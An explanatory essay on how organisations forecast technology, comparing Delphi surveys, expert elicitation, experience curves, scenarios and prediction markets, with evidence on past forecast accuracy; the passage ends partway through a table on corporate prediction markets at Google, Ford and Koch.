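# Forecasting technological progress for strategic planning, and prediction markets on AI

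## How organisations forecast technology and how a prediction market works

Technology forecasting means estimating when a technology will arrive, how well it will work, what it will cost or how quickly people will adopt it. Governments and companies use these estimates to plan research, investment and regulation. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces the modern discipline to 1945, when Theodore von Karman led a survey of wartime technology for the US Army Air Forces. Prediction markets are a newer method, in which people trade contracts whose payout depends on whether a stated event happens. The trading price serves as a forecast.

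Forecasters help with problems like the one facing the bank HSBC. A sufficiently large quantum computer would break much of the encryption that now protects payments and customer records, and nobody can say when one will exist. HSBC's *Increasing focus on quantum timelines demands a disciplined response* describes a group-wide programme to replace the vulnerable encryption in time. When the programme began four years ago, one widely cited estimate was that breaking RSA-2048, a standard form of encryption, would take 20 million physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer). Google's latest estimate is below 1 million. Waiting is risky even if the machine is a decade off, because an attacker can store intercepted data today and decrypt it later, but moving early is also risky because different countries may settle on different replacement standards. Regulators have had to write rules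 without knowing when the machine will arrive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to finish planning by 2028, move their highest-priority systems by 2031 and complete the switch by 2035.

HSBC does not need to know the exact year. The National Research Council committee argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads people to better decisions than they would have made without it, and that accuracy is desirable but not strictly necessary. This standard is sensible but hard to apply, since nobody can observe the decision the bank would have made without a forecast. It does explain why some planning methods give a date or a cost curve, one gives a probability, and others give a story with no likelihood.

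### The planning methods

The RAND Corporation, which began in the late 1940s as an adviser to the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method to avoid problems that arise when experts forecast in meetings. One forceful person can sway the others, the discussion can drift to irrelevant matters, and members who want agreement can stop criticising. In a Delphi study the experts do not need to meet. An organiser sends each of them a questionnaire, collects their answers and reasons, and sends back an anonymous summary, typically with the median answer. The experts then answer again and may change their minds. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds, or once the answers agree or stop changing.

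Japan has run national Delphi surveys since 1971. *重要技術領域の設定に基づく研究支援* (文部科学省, 2025), a science ministry briefing on research support for priority technologies, describes the twelfth. The organisers drew up 836 topics in eight fields, looking ahead to 2055, and 6,073 specialists answered in June and July of 2024. The same people then saw the first-round results, and 4,761 of them answered again. The analysts used only the second set of answers. According to NISTEP, the institute that runs the surveys, experts in the 2019 edition chose among five-year periods, such as 2031 to 2035, for the arrival of each technology. This produces a typical date for each technology. The share of experts who chose a period before 2035 is different from the probability of arrival by 2035. For example, every expert might pick 2036 to 2040 as the most likely period while giving an earlier arrival a 40% chance.

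Repeating the questions changes the answers. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba found that when the median date changed between rounds, it tended to move two or three years later. In about half the topics, the spread of answers shrank to around five years. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because people can converge on a wrong date by deferring to the median. The ministry itself lists the burying of minority opinions as a weakness and worries that the method misses breakthroughs.

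In expert elicitation, the organiser asks specialists directly for probabilities or numerical ranges, usually because the data for a statistical estimate do not exist. Formal protocols differ mainly in how they combine the answers. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for public health economic modellers, includes two of the leading protocols alongside Delphi. Under the Cooke protocol, experts also estimate some quantities that the researcher already knows, and those who do well on them are given more weight. Under the Sheffield protocol (SHELF), experts first judge alone, then discuss their reasons until they reach a consensus. The European Food Safety Authority has its own protocol, and *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* lists the expense of doing it well as its main weakness.

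HSBC takes its planning figure from a lighter exercise. Mosca and Piani (2025), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, surveyed 26 specialists and reported a 28–49% chance of a quantum computer able to break current cryptography within ten years, and 51–70% within fifteen. For the previous edition, each expert picked a band of likelihood for each of several periods, from 5 to 30 years, according to *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024). Mosca and Piani then averaged the answers twice, once using the upper end of each band (the "optimistic" reading) and once more cautiously. If the 2025 edition used the same method, 28% and 49% are two readings of the same answers, and the gap between them does not measure how far the experts disagree. The equivalent ten-year figures a year earlier were 19% and 34%. The window moved by only one year, so most of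 that rise must come from experts changing their minds or from a change in the panel. Panels can also be badly wrong as a group, as one was in 2015 about how fast wind power would get cheaper, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*.

Trend extrapolation appears not to rely on opinion. An analyst fits a curve to past data and extends it, assuming that whatever drove the trend will keep driving it. Moore's law, which projects future computer processing power from its historical rate of improvement, is a famous example. For costs, analysts often use an experience curve, in which cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. If the learning rate is r, the cost after n doublings is the starting cost times (1 − r)ⁿ. With a learning rate of 20%, a device that costs $100 today costs $80 after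 one doubling, $64 after two and about $51 after three. Because the curve relates cost to production rather than time, a planner who wants the cost in 2040 must also forecast how much the industry will have built by then.

In *GenCost 2025-26*, Graham, Hayward and Foster (2026) publish projections of this sort for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, covering the costs of electricity generation, storage and hydrogen. Australia's energy market operator, AEMO (2026), endorsed the projections as independent guidance for planning, and CSIRO says they are an important input to the system plan that AEMO updates every two years. Learning rates, climate policy and limits on resources are among the main drivers of the projections. CSIRO varies these between scenarios to get a likely range of costs, and acknowledges that the possible range is wider. It does not attach probabilities, so a grid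 planner cannot tell from the projections how likely batteries are to cost less than a given amount in 2035. An analyst could estimate that probability by measuring how far similar trends have departed from their curves in the past.

To make a technology roadmap, specialists in an industry set out the performance its products will need in each coming period, then work back to the problems that engineers must solve first. The chip industry maintains one through the IEEE, the engineers' professional association. In IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024), teams of specialists cover separate parts of the field under an international committee. The topics on IEEE's *IRDS* page, which also carries a 2025 update, range from manufacturing yield to the devices that might succeed today's transistors. Dates in a roadmap are closer to targets than to predictions,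 and replacing them with probabilities would undermine their purpose. Suppliers who believe the dates will invest to meet them, so a roadmap can help to bring about the progress it describes.

Scenario planners write several accounts of the future, each consistent within itself, and ask how a strategy would fare in all of them. The leadership of Shell, the oil company, has used scenarios in its decisions for more than 50 years. Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) describes three. Archipelagos, in which countries put their own security first, and Surge, in which AI transforms the economy, are exploratory, meaning that they assume no particular outcome. Horizon is normative; it assumes that society tries to limit warming to 1.5°C and describes how it might. The scenarios include detailed numbers, such as 2.5°C of warming in 2100 in Archipelagos, but the numbers follow from the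 story. Shell states plainly that it does not intend the scenarios as forecasts and wants managers to consider "even events that may only be remotely possible".

Horizon scanning comes earlier in the process than any of these. The UK's Government Office for Science, in *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*, defines it as a technique for systematically identifying threats, risks, emerging issues and opportunities. Researchers at Japan's ministry, for example, ask a network of about 1,600 specialists which developments they have noticed. In 2023 they collected 652 technologies that the specialists expected to see realised and another 183 whose feasibility was unclear but which could change a great deal. The resulting list helps to set the topics for the Delphi survey.

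Of these methods, only expert elicitation routinely gives planners a probability. Delphi organisers could ask for one but often ask for a date instead, while scenario planners and horizon scanners refuse on principle to give one. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, defends this refusal by arguing that predictions close off possible futures, whereas foresight considers a range of outcomes, including unlikely ones, and lets people discuss which they would prefer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a more practical case in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study that language models mostly drafted under human direction. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the researchers want governments to treat advanced AI the same way. They add that knowing an event has a 20% chance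 of happening does little to help an official judge whether a given policy would change that chance.

This is persuasive about what to prepare for, but less so about how much to spend. HSBC could write two plausible stories, one in which encryption fails in 2029 and another in which it fails in 2045. The right budget for the next three years depends heavily on how likely the first one is.

### From a contract to a probability

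A prediction market produces a probability that changes as people trade. Traders usually buy and sell event contracts, which pay a fixed sum, normally $1, if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who buys a contract at 30 cents gains 70 cents if the event happens by the deadline and loses the 30 cents if it does not. Another trader takes the opposite side for 70 cents, and the winner receives the combined $1. Either trader can usually sell early at the current price. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* points out that the price comes from this buying and selling, not from a bookmaker. On some platforms, an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price, takes the place of the other trader.

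A trader who believes the event has probability p expects the contract to pay p dollars on average, so buying it at 30 cents brings an expected gain of p − 0.30 dollars. If the trader believes the chance is 45%, that gain is 15 cents per contract. A trader who believes the chance is 20% can buy the other side for 70 cents, which is worth 80 cents on that belief, and expects to make 10 cents. At p = 0.30, neither side offers an expected gain. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until nobody with money to spare sees a gain worth having, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of roughly 30%. Fees, thin trading and the cost of tying up money until the payout can all move the price away from what traders believe. There are also two prices at any moment, the best offer to buy and the best offer to sell. Analysts generally take the midpoint, so offers of 28 and 32 cents count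 as 30%.

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for expecting such a price to be informative. In 1945, as the magazine Asterisk (2026) summarises it, he argued that prices gather knowledge scattered among many people, much of it local and hard to put into words, better than any central planner could. On this view, an engineer who knows that a component is late and an investor who knows that a start-up has run out of cash can both move the price of a contract on quantum computing without meeting or explaining themselves to a panel. Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other prominent scholars argued in a 2007 statement that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". At the time, Americans could legally trade on them only for very low stakes, according to *Prediction Markets Redux* (2026), a post on the computer-science blog Computational Complexity.

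Hayek's argument requires that people with the relevant knowledge find it worthwhile to trade. When Kalshi, a US exchange for event contracts, opened in July 2021, it offered weekly contracts on Covid case numbers, which many experts had wanted. According to Asterisk, trading averaged only $8,000 per market. A contract on German cases exceeding 35,000 in the last week of December stood at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it paid out. There were several such misses, though one alone would prove little, because 3% events do sometimes happen. Heavier trading does not reliably make markets more accurate. The Asterisk essayist examined Kalshi and its rival Polymarket from January 2024 to early March 2026 and found that heavier trading was associated with greater accuracy in markets that lasted at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample, but found no significant relationship in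 shorter ones. Heavily traded markets may attract people who bet for entertainment, or may be dominated by a few large bettors.

Some of the scattered knowledge is also information that traders have no right to use. A US soldier made about $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified information about a coming raid in Venezuela. Computational Complexity suggests that trades like this probably improve the forecast in the short run but could drive away everyone who fears trading against an insider, leaving a smaller crowd to learn from.

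### What exactly the traders are betting on

Every contract needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event counts as having happened. In 2006 North Korea launched a test missile that came down outside the country. Traders who had bet on this got nothing, because the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that the missile had left North Korean airspace, and the blog Computational Complexity reports that the department never did. The blogger would like to see contracts on whether the RSA numbers, a set of large published integers, will be factored by a given date. Anyone can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying the factors.

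The wording of the question also matters for the bank. Around June 1, 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance that a quantum computer would derive the private key of an existing Bitcoin address at 3% by the end of 2026 and 16% by the end of 2027. HSBC could not use these numbers in place of the expert survey's 28–49%, which covers ten years and a machine able to break standard cryptography in general. Still, the 16% looks high. In 2024, even the optimistic reading of Mosca and Piani's expert survey gave only about 14% over five years. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, told Scientific American that the market's timing was probably too optimistic, though some specialists do think the feat is possible within a few years. A trader who put the true chance at 5% could have bet against it for 84 cents and expected 95 cents back on average, but a gain of about 13% over some nineteen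 months is only a moderate incentive to correct the price.

The same article reports that Polymarket prices implied a 34% chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record, close to climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projection of 28%. Temperature data are public and arrive continuously, so traders can follow projections like Hausfather's, and a planner who already reads them learns little from the price. A market adds more when the evidence is private or dispersed, but that is also when outsiders find it hardest to judge whether the traders know anything.

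Platforms differ in what participants stand to lose. Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money markets. Manifold uses play money and, unlike the other two, lets users write their own questions. Metaculus has no trading and instead combines its members' probabilities into a crowd forecast. According to Asterisk, sport accounts for roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, and sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections account for over 80% on Polymarket. A planner with an unusual question will therefore often have to choose between a site where forecasters risk real money and one that covers the question. A question about post-quantum standards, for example, may attract a careful answer on Metaculus but never appear on Kalshi or Polymarket.

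### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome cannot show that a 30% forecast was wrong, so forecasters need to judge many forecasts together. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them should happen. But calibrated forecasts don't always help people make decisions. Someone who knows that three in ten projects of a certain kind succeed can give every such project a 30% chance and be well calibrated, without helping an investor choose between them.

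The Brier score also rewards forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 30% chance and another gives it 10%. If it happens, the first scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 and the second (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. If it does not, they score 0.09 and 0.01. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, which is a useful benchmark.

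Squaring the gap gives forecasters an incentive to be honest. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term reflects how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot control. The second is the penalty for stating anything other than p. If the true probability is 30%, stating 30% gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 10% gives 0.25.

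The first term also makes scores from different sets of questions hard to compare. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on average on events with a true chance of 50%, but about 0.02 on events with a true chance of 2%, so a site full of near-certainties will look very accurate. To rank two sources fairly, an analyst has to score them on the same questions at the same dates. The Asterisk essayist, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, tried to compare the real-money exchanges with Manifold and Metaculus and found too few questions in common. The essayist judges that the operators of the big exchanges have not yet shown that they beat earlier forecasting methods, although Polymarket's chief executive has called the site "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now".

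## Past technology forecasts compared with what happened

Many old technology forecasts survive, but few can be scored for accuracy. Many give no date, and others are worded so loosely that readers could disagree about whether they came true. The best evidence comes from lists of inventions that experts expected by a given year and from estimates of what energy technologies would cost. Experts made large errors in both, but of different kinds.

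### Lists of inventions

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the century ended. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges from a range of scientific fields rate each forecast on a scale from 1 to 5. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the grading. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant "not yet", and a 5 meant a baffling prediction. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred passed. The judges gave some of their best ratings to the pervasive business use of computers and to satellite broadcasts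 direct to homes, and some of their worst to human hibernation and to mining with nuclear explosives.

Under this strict rule, a forecast could fail even if most of the panel thought it had come true. For example, if five judges rated it 2 and the other three rated it 3, the average was about 2.4 and the forecast failed. Andy Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, regraded the list alone and concluded that 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by the turn of the century and that another 25% were close. An honest grader could report anything from 45% to nearly 75%, depending on how much credit they gave near misses. Albright kept all hundred forecasts in the sample, however vague, and the judges disagreed most about ambiguous entries such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

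The differences between fields are more useful to a planner than the overall result. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright suggests this is because the underlying technologies had already been getting steadily cheaper and more capable by 1967, so forecasters could extend those trends and ask what they would make possible. But he proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and one field out of nine might have done well for some other reason.

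*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robotics were more accurate, though the data did not explain why. The main test covered nine attributes of each forecast, including its method, its time horizon, the maturity of the technology and the type of publication. Only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy.

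Each of these forecasts named the year in which an event would happen. Under the scoring rule given in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), a forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 has a ten-year horizon, so the event had to happen between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those looking eleven years or more ahead. This drop understates the loss of accuracy, because the rule allows larger errors on longer forecasts. A 20-year forecast could miss by six years and still succeed, while a five-year forecast could miss by only eighteen months.

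The article is part of the research that the Tauri Group, a consultancy, did for the US Department of Defense. According to the website New Space Economy, an early project verified 310 forecasts. In a larger 2012 project, the analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, rejected 187 of them (8%) as too vague, incomplete or otherwise unfit to assess, and checked 1,055 of the rest against later evidence. Vagueness is probably more common than 8% suggests, because the analysts would not have counted the vaguest remarks about the future as forecasts.

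Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, produced the most accurate forecasts, but events that experts predicted were more likely to have happened at some point, on time or not. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. Part of this difference may arise because analysts can extend a trend only for technologies that somebody has been measuring, and their timing may be easier to predict. Events were as likely to arrive early as late, so adding a few years to every forecast would not have corrected the errors.

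Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much better record over a longer horizon. They took 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a novel, and left out statements too vague to assess. Ten senior Army technologists graded the predictions, and Kott wrote on the defence website War on the Rocks that about 70–80% proved right. Lenient grading rules explain at least some of the improvement. A technology counted if a tested prototype, a commercial product or an experimental deployment existed by 2020 in any technologically developed country, even if it had appeared ten years early or no army had bought it. The result is therefore more encouraging for officials who want to know which weapons will be feasible in 25 years than for those who need to know when an adversary will have them.

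### Wright's law and its margin of error

Anyone forecasting costs can compare the experts with an experience curve. Theodore Wright proposed the idea in 1936 after studying aircraft production. Wright's law is

c = a·x^(−b)

where x is the number of units produced so far, c is the cost of a unit at that point, a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting point. For a 20% fall per doubling, 2^(−b) has to equal 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. An industry that goes from 10,000 units to 80,000 has doubled its cumulative production three times. Its cost falls to 8^(−0.32), or about 51%, of what it was, just as the $100 device fell to about $51.

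The traditional estimate is that a technology's cost falls by 20% each time its cumulative production doubles. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) think this figure almost certainly reflects a biased sample of early examples. Their estimates imply a fall of 23% per doubling for solar panels, about 44% for transistors and only 5% for wind turbines. The time a doubling takes also varies. Cumulative production of solar panels doubled about every 2.2 years, so three doublings took six or seven years. An industry whose cumulative production grows by 10% a year needs almost 22 years for three doublings.

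Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six rules for forecasting costs on 62 technologies and found that Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production, gave the best forecasts. A generalised Moore's law, in which the cost falls by a constant percentage every year, did almost as well. The two rules give nearly the same answer when production grows at a steady rate, as it usually has. The difference matters when a government considers subsidising production to bring the cost down. That works only if extra production causes the fall in cost, and the historical data don't show whether it does, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

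Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, developed a way to turn a single trend line into a range of possible costs. They pretended to be at some point in the past, fitted a trend to the costs known by then, forecast the later ones and recorded the errors. Forecasters call this hindcasting. Farmer and Lafond repeated it from many starting years for 53 technologies, and Lafond and colleagues then did the same for Wright's law with 51, usually fitting the trend to only six years of data. Costs fluctuate more in some industries than in others, so the researchers scaled each error by the technology's own volatility before pooling them. The pooled errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as theory predicts. In the simplest version,

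variance of the error = K²(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the typical size of a yearly surprise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of yearly changes behind the trend. Errors are in logarithms of cost, so a range extends by a multiple and not by a fixed number of dollars. The τ inside the bracket comes from future shocks, which accumulate year after year. The τ²/m comes from uncertainty about the trend itself, since a slight error in the slope becomes a large error in the distant future.

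For solar panels, Lafond and colleagues had 40 yearly changes and a K of about 0.145. Ten years ahead, the bracket comes to 10 + 100/40 = 12.5. They also raise the variance by a factor of about 1.37, because one year's surprise tends to carry over into the next. The standard deviation is then the square root of 0.145² × 1.37 × 12.5, or about 0.6. If production keeps growing at its past rate, the central forecast is that panels will cost 30% of their starting price after ten years. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations in each direction, which means dividing and multiplying that 30% by about 3.2, so it runs from 9% to 97%. From four decades of data on one of the most consistent cost declines in energy, a careful forecaster could have said that panels would very probably get cheaper and might get ten times cheaper. Even this range is too narrow for most practical purposes, because Lafond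 and colleagues assumed in their hindcasts that future production was known, and a real planner would have to forecast that too.

### Experts and trend models on energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checks two sets of cost forecasts for six energy technologies against the costs observed in 2019. Experts had made the first set in earlier years. The second set is what four trend models, variants of Wright's law and Moore's law, would have forecast from various years in the past. Both sets gave ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost about nine times in ten if they are well calibrated.

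The models predicted 2019 costs better than the experts did. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, reports that the models' ranges were much more likely to contain the 2019 cost and that their median forecasts were closer to it for five of the six technologies. Yet both experts and models overestimated costs for five of the six. Meng and colleagues also found that the experts' ranges for 2030 were generally narrower than the models', which is hard to justify given the experts' record.

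Six technologies are a small sample, and the forecasts for them were not fully independent. Policies and market forces were changing the whole energy sector during these years, so one surprise could have made several forecasts wrong at once. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead. The researchers do not conclude that models generally forecast better than experts.

Experts surveyed by the US laboratory Berkeley Lab in 2015 underestimated how far the cost of wind power would fall, which is a reason for caution about such forecasts. The lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) compares their forecasts with what happened. The experts gave costs only a 10% chance of falling below their low estimate. Onshore costs fell by 28–36% between 2014 and 2019, to well below that estimate. When the researchers surveyed 140 experts in 2020, the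 new projections were about half the old ones, mainly because they started from a lower current cost. Both panels expected roughly the same percentage fall from their own starting points.

A trend model would not have avoided the 2015 panel's error. The cost of onshore wind power had historically fallen by 10–20% per doubling of capacity, but between 2014 and 2019 it fell by 35–46%. Some studies had found offshore costs rising before 2014, so an analyst extending that trend would probably have forecast further increases, whereas the experts expected costs to fall. The survey team suggested that competitive auctions, larger turbines and low interest rates, among other factors, contributed to the error, although it had asked the experts to ignore general movements in interest rates.

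### When a trend is no help

HSBC cannot use an experience curve to decide when to replace its encryption. Nobody has built a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048, so there is no cost or production data to extrapolate from. Even good data on the size of existing machines would have been a poor guide, because estimates of the size required have fallen so much.

When cost data for a new technology are missing, data from similar older technologies can partly fill the gap. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes one way to do this. Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components are and how much customisation they need, then assigned it the learning rates of existing technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected cost ranges overlapped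 with actual costs by 83–100%. Experts using this method judge the design, which they can examine, while the cost projection comes from the data. But three technologies whose costs were already known are a weak test, and the method would not help much with a machine as unusual as a quantum computer.

A forecast based on a long record can still be wrong if the trend changes. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of the cost of reaching orbit, finds that around 2010 launch costs began to fall by more with each doubling. A curve fitted to the earlier decades would therefore have overestimated later costs. The study's central projection is that the cost per kilogram will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, provided that the mass sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year. That projection depends on there being enough customers for all those launches.

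Battery price forecasts can depend heavily on how fast production is assumed to grow. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which suggested that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. The paper argues for using a learning curve instead, with costs falling 28% per doubling of production, and forecasts a price of $27 in 2050. Falling from $100 to $27 takes about four doublings, or about six years at the 60% annual production growth the paper reports, so a date of 2050 implies that growth will slow sharply. That slowdown may well happen, but predicting it requires a judgment about demand, which past cost data cannot provide.

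The analyst must also decide which production to count. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water and make hydrogen, and finds that different reasonable models give materially different projections from the same learning rate. Suppose manufacturers have built 100 electrolysers, including ten of a new design, and then build ten more of the new design. If only the new design's own production counts, it has doubled, so a 20% learning rate makes the design 20% cheaper. If all electrolysers share one curve, production has risen by only 10% and the cost falls by about 3%.

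### Why the experts were wrong

Overconfidence is the easiest cause to demonstrate. Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of their hundred innovations one could find a responsible opinion calling it very likely, and that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive. The book also has a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, with odds ranging from five to one against to five to one in favor, which implies that everything on the main list had a chance above 83%. If they had given each innovation a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. By comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a moderately hard general-knowledge question tend to be right 70–80% of the time.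 Kahn and Wiener might have objected to being scored this way, since they also wrote that the book did not try to predict the future. In the wind surveys, the experts who did better in 2015 tended to be those who had given wider ranges, which is some evidence that humility helps.

Vague forecasts are hard to learn from. In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) examined forty "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* picked between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too broad to assess, including "enviromatics" and "untangling code". Nobody can prove such a forecast wrong, so the forecaster never finds out how good it was.

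Funk's results for the other 33 suggest that the magazine confused invention with adoption. It had promised technologies that would soon have a profound effect on the economy, but by about 2015 only four had annual sales above $10 billion, and fourteen had sales below $100 million. Over the same period, eight technologies it never picked passed $10 billion, including smartphones at $400 billion and cloud computing at $175 billion. Funk blames an excessive focus on university science. The editors consulted leading experts, apparently mostly academics, who could recognise an important laboratory result but had no special knowledge of what people would buy. Sales in one year are a crude measure of success, though. Natural language processing, which was on the 2001 list, had sales of only $1–5 billion when Funk looked, but chatbots have since made it seem an excellent choice.

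Slow updating is harder to separate from the other causes, because a published forecast can go out of date even when the forecaster has changed their mind. An expert surveyed in 2015 may have revised their view by 2017, while planners kept using the published number until the next survey in 2020. Forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States are a clearer case. Farmer and Lafond note that these were consistently too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Forecasters who were learning from their mistakes should have corrected such an error much sooner, unless they had reasons not to. Farmer and Lafond list vested interest, herding and reliance on the same information as possible sources of bias in expert opinion. The nuclear forecasts also erred in the opposite direction from those for wind and batteries, so planners cannot assume that experts are too pessimistic about technology.

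### Bringing in other kinds of expert

One proposed remedy is to combine engineers' judgments, over several rounds, with those of people who understand public policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. This approach addresses both overconfidence and the tendency to confuse invention with adoption. It suits the wind case, where auctions and interest rates mattered as well as engineering. But a briefing can help only if somebody thinks to include the right factor. In 2015, a policy specialist might have made the wind experts less certain but still not convinced them that costs would fall by a third in five years.

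Wider ranges are also not necessarily better, since a range can be wide enough to avoid any error and still be useless. The pilot result shows only that the ranges grew. A fair test would penalise width as well as misses. A standard score for 90% ranges takes the width and adds 20 times the distance by which the true value falls outside; lower is better. Suppose one panel expects a battery to cost $110–150 and a briefed panel expects $80–200. If the actual cost is $130, the first panel scores 40 and the second 120. If it is $100, the first scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240 and the second still scores 120. If the narrow range's misses are always by $10 and the wide range never misses, the briefing improves the average score only if the narrow range misses more than 40% of the time. Experts on energy costs may well have been that unreliable, but the pilot does not establish it.

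How an organiser conducts the interview can have a similar effect at less expense. In an analysis of 19 energy-cost elicitations covering 215 experts, people gave wider ranges in person than by post or online. Researchers could test either approach without waiting decades by asking the same experts about costs that the researchers already know, as in the Cooke protocol, and checking whether the briefed forecasters' wider ranges earn better scores.

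## Forecasting markets inside companies and governments

Several companies and governments have run internal prediction markets, in which their own staff trade on the outcomes of future events. Organisers do not have to decide in advance who is worth consulting, as they would when interviewing specialists. They hope instead that whoever has useful information will trade on it. Traders usually compete for points, prestige or a small prize. In the best-studied cases, market prices were at least as accurate as the organisation's existing forecasts, but most of the markets have closed.

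### Sales forecasts at Hewlett-Packard

Chen and Plott (2002), in *Information Aggregation Mechanisms*, describe twelve markets they ran at the computer maker Hewlett-Packard between 1996 and 1999. One was about the staff profit-sharing bonus, and the others were about monthly sales of particular products, usually three months ahead because managers had little use for shorter forecasts. The organisers divided the range of possible sales into eight to ten intervals, each with a contract that paid $1 if sales fell inside it. The prices therefore gave a probability distribution for sales, from which an expected value could be calculated. For example, if contracts on 0–100, 101–200 and 201–300 units cost 20, 50 and 30 cents, expected sales are about 0.2 × 50 + 0.5 × 150 + 0.3 × 250 = 160 units.

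Between 7 and 26 people traded in each market. Most worked in marketing or finance, but the organisers added about five from the company's research laboratories, who knew little about sales, to give the others somebody to trade with. Each market ran for a week and opened only at lunchtime and overnight, so that trading would not distract people from their jobs. The organisers gave everyone starting cash and shares because the company did not want employees to lose their own money.

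Hewlett-Packard had an official forecast for eight of the twelve questions, and the market was closer in six of them. In the market's best case, sales came to 220, against a market forecast of 230 and an official forecast of 249. Over all eight, the market missed by about 20% on average and the official forecast by about 22%. About half of that small advantage comes from the one product in the best case. When the official forecast was badly wrong, the market usually was too, probably because the traders had much the same information as the official forecasters. For one product, both forecasts were around 1,800 units and the company sold 1,152.

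The comparison is also not entirely fair to either side. Managers used the official forecast to set quotas and pay, so the forecasters may not have been aiming only at accuracy. Anecdotal evidence also suggests that staff consulted the market when they prepared some of the official forecasts, which would have made the two look more alike. The market did better on the simpler question of whether sales would be above or below the official figure, which its prices correctly indicated in all eight cases. *A Parimutuel-like Mechanism from Information Aggregation* reports a similarly modest advantage in a later test at Intel, where a betting pool among employees gave a better sales forecast than the official one 59% of the time.

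### Google, Ford and Koch

Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, had far more data, from Google, Ford and Koch Industries, a producer of fuels, chemicals and other basic materials. (The published version of the study calls Koch "Firm X".)

| | Google | Ford | Koch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period studied | April 2005 to September 2007 | May to December 2010 | March 2008 to January 2013 |
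| Who could trade | All employees | Staff in marketing, engineering and design | 58 invited employees |
| People who traded | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Questions | 270 | 149 | 1,345 |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for several $100 gift certificates | Published rankings only |
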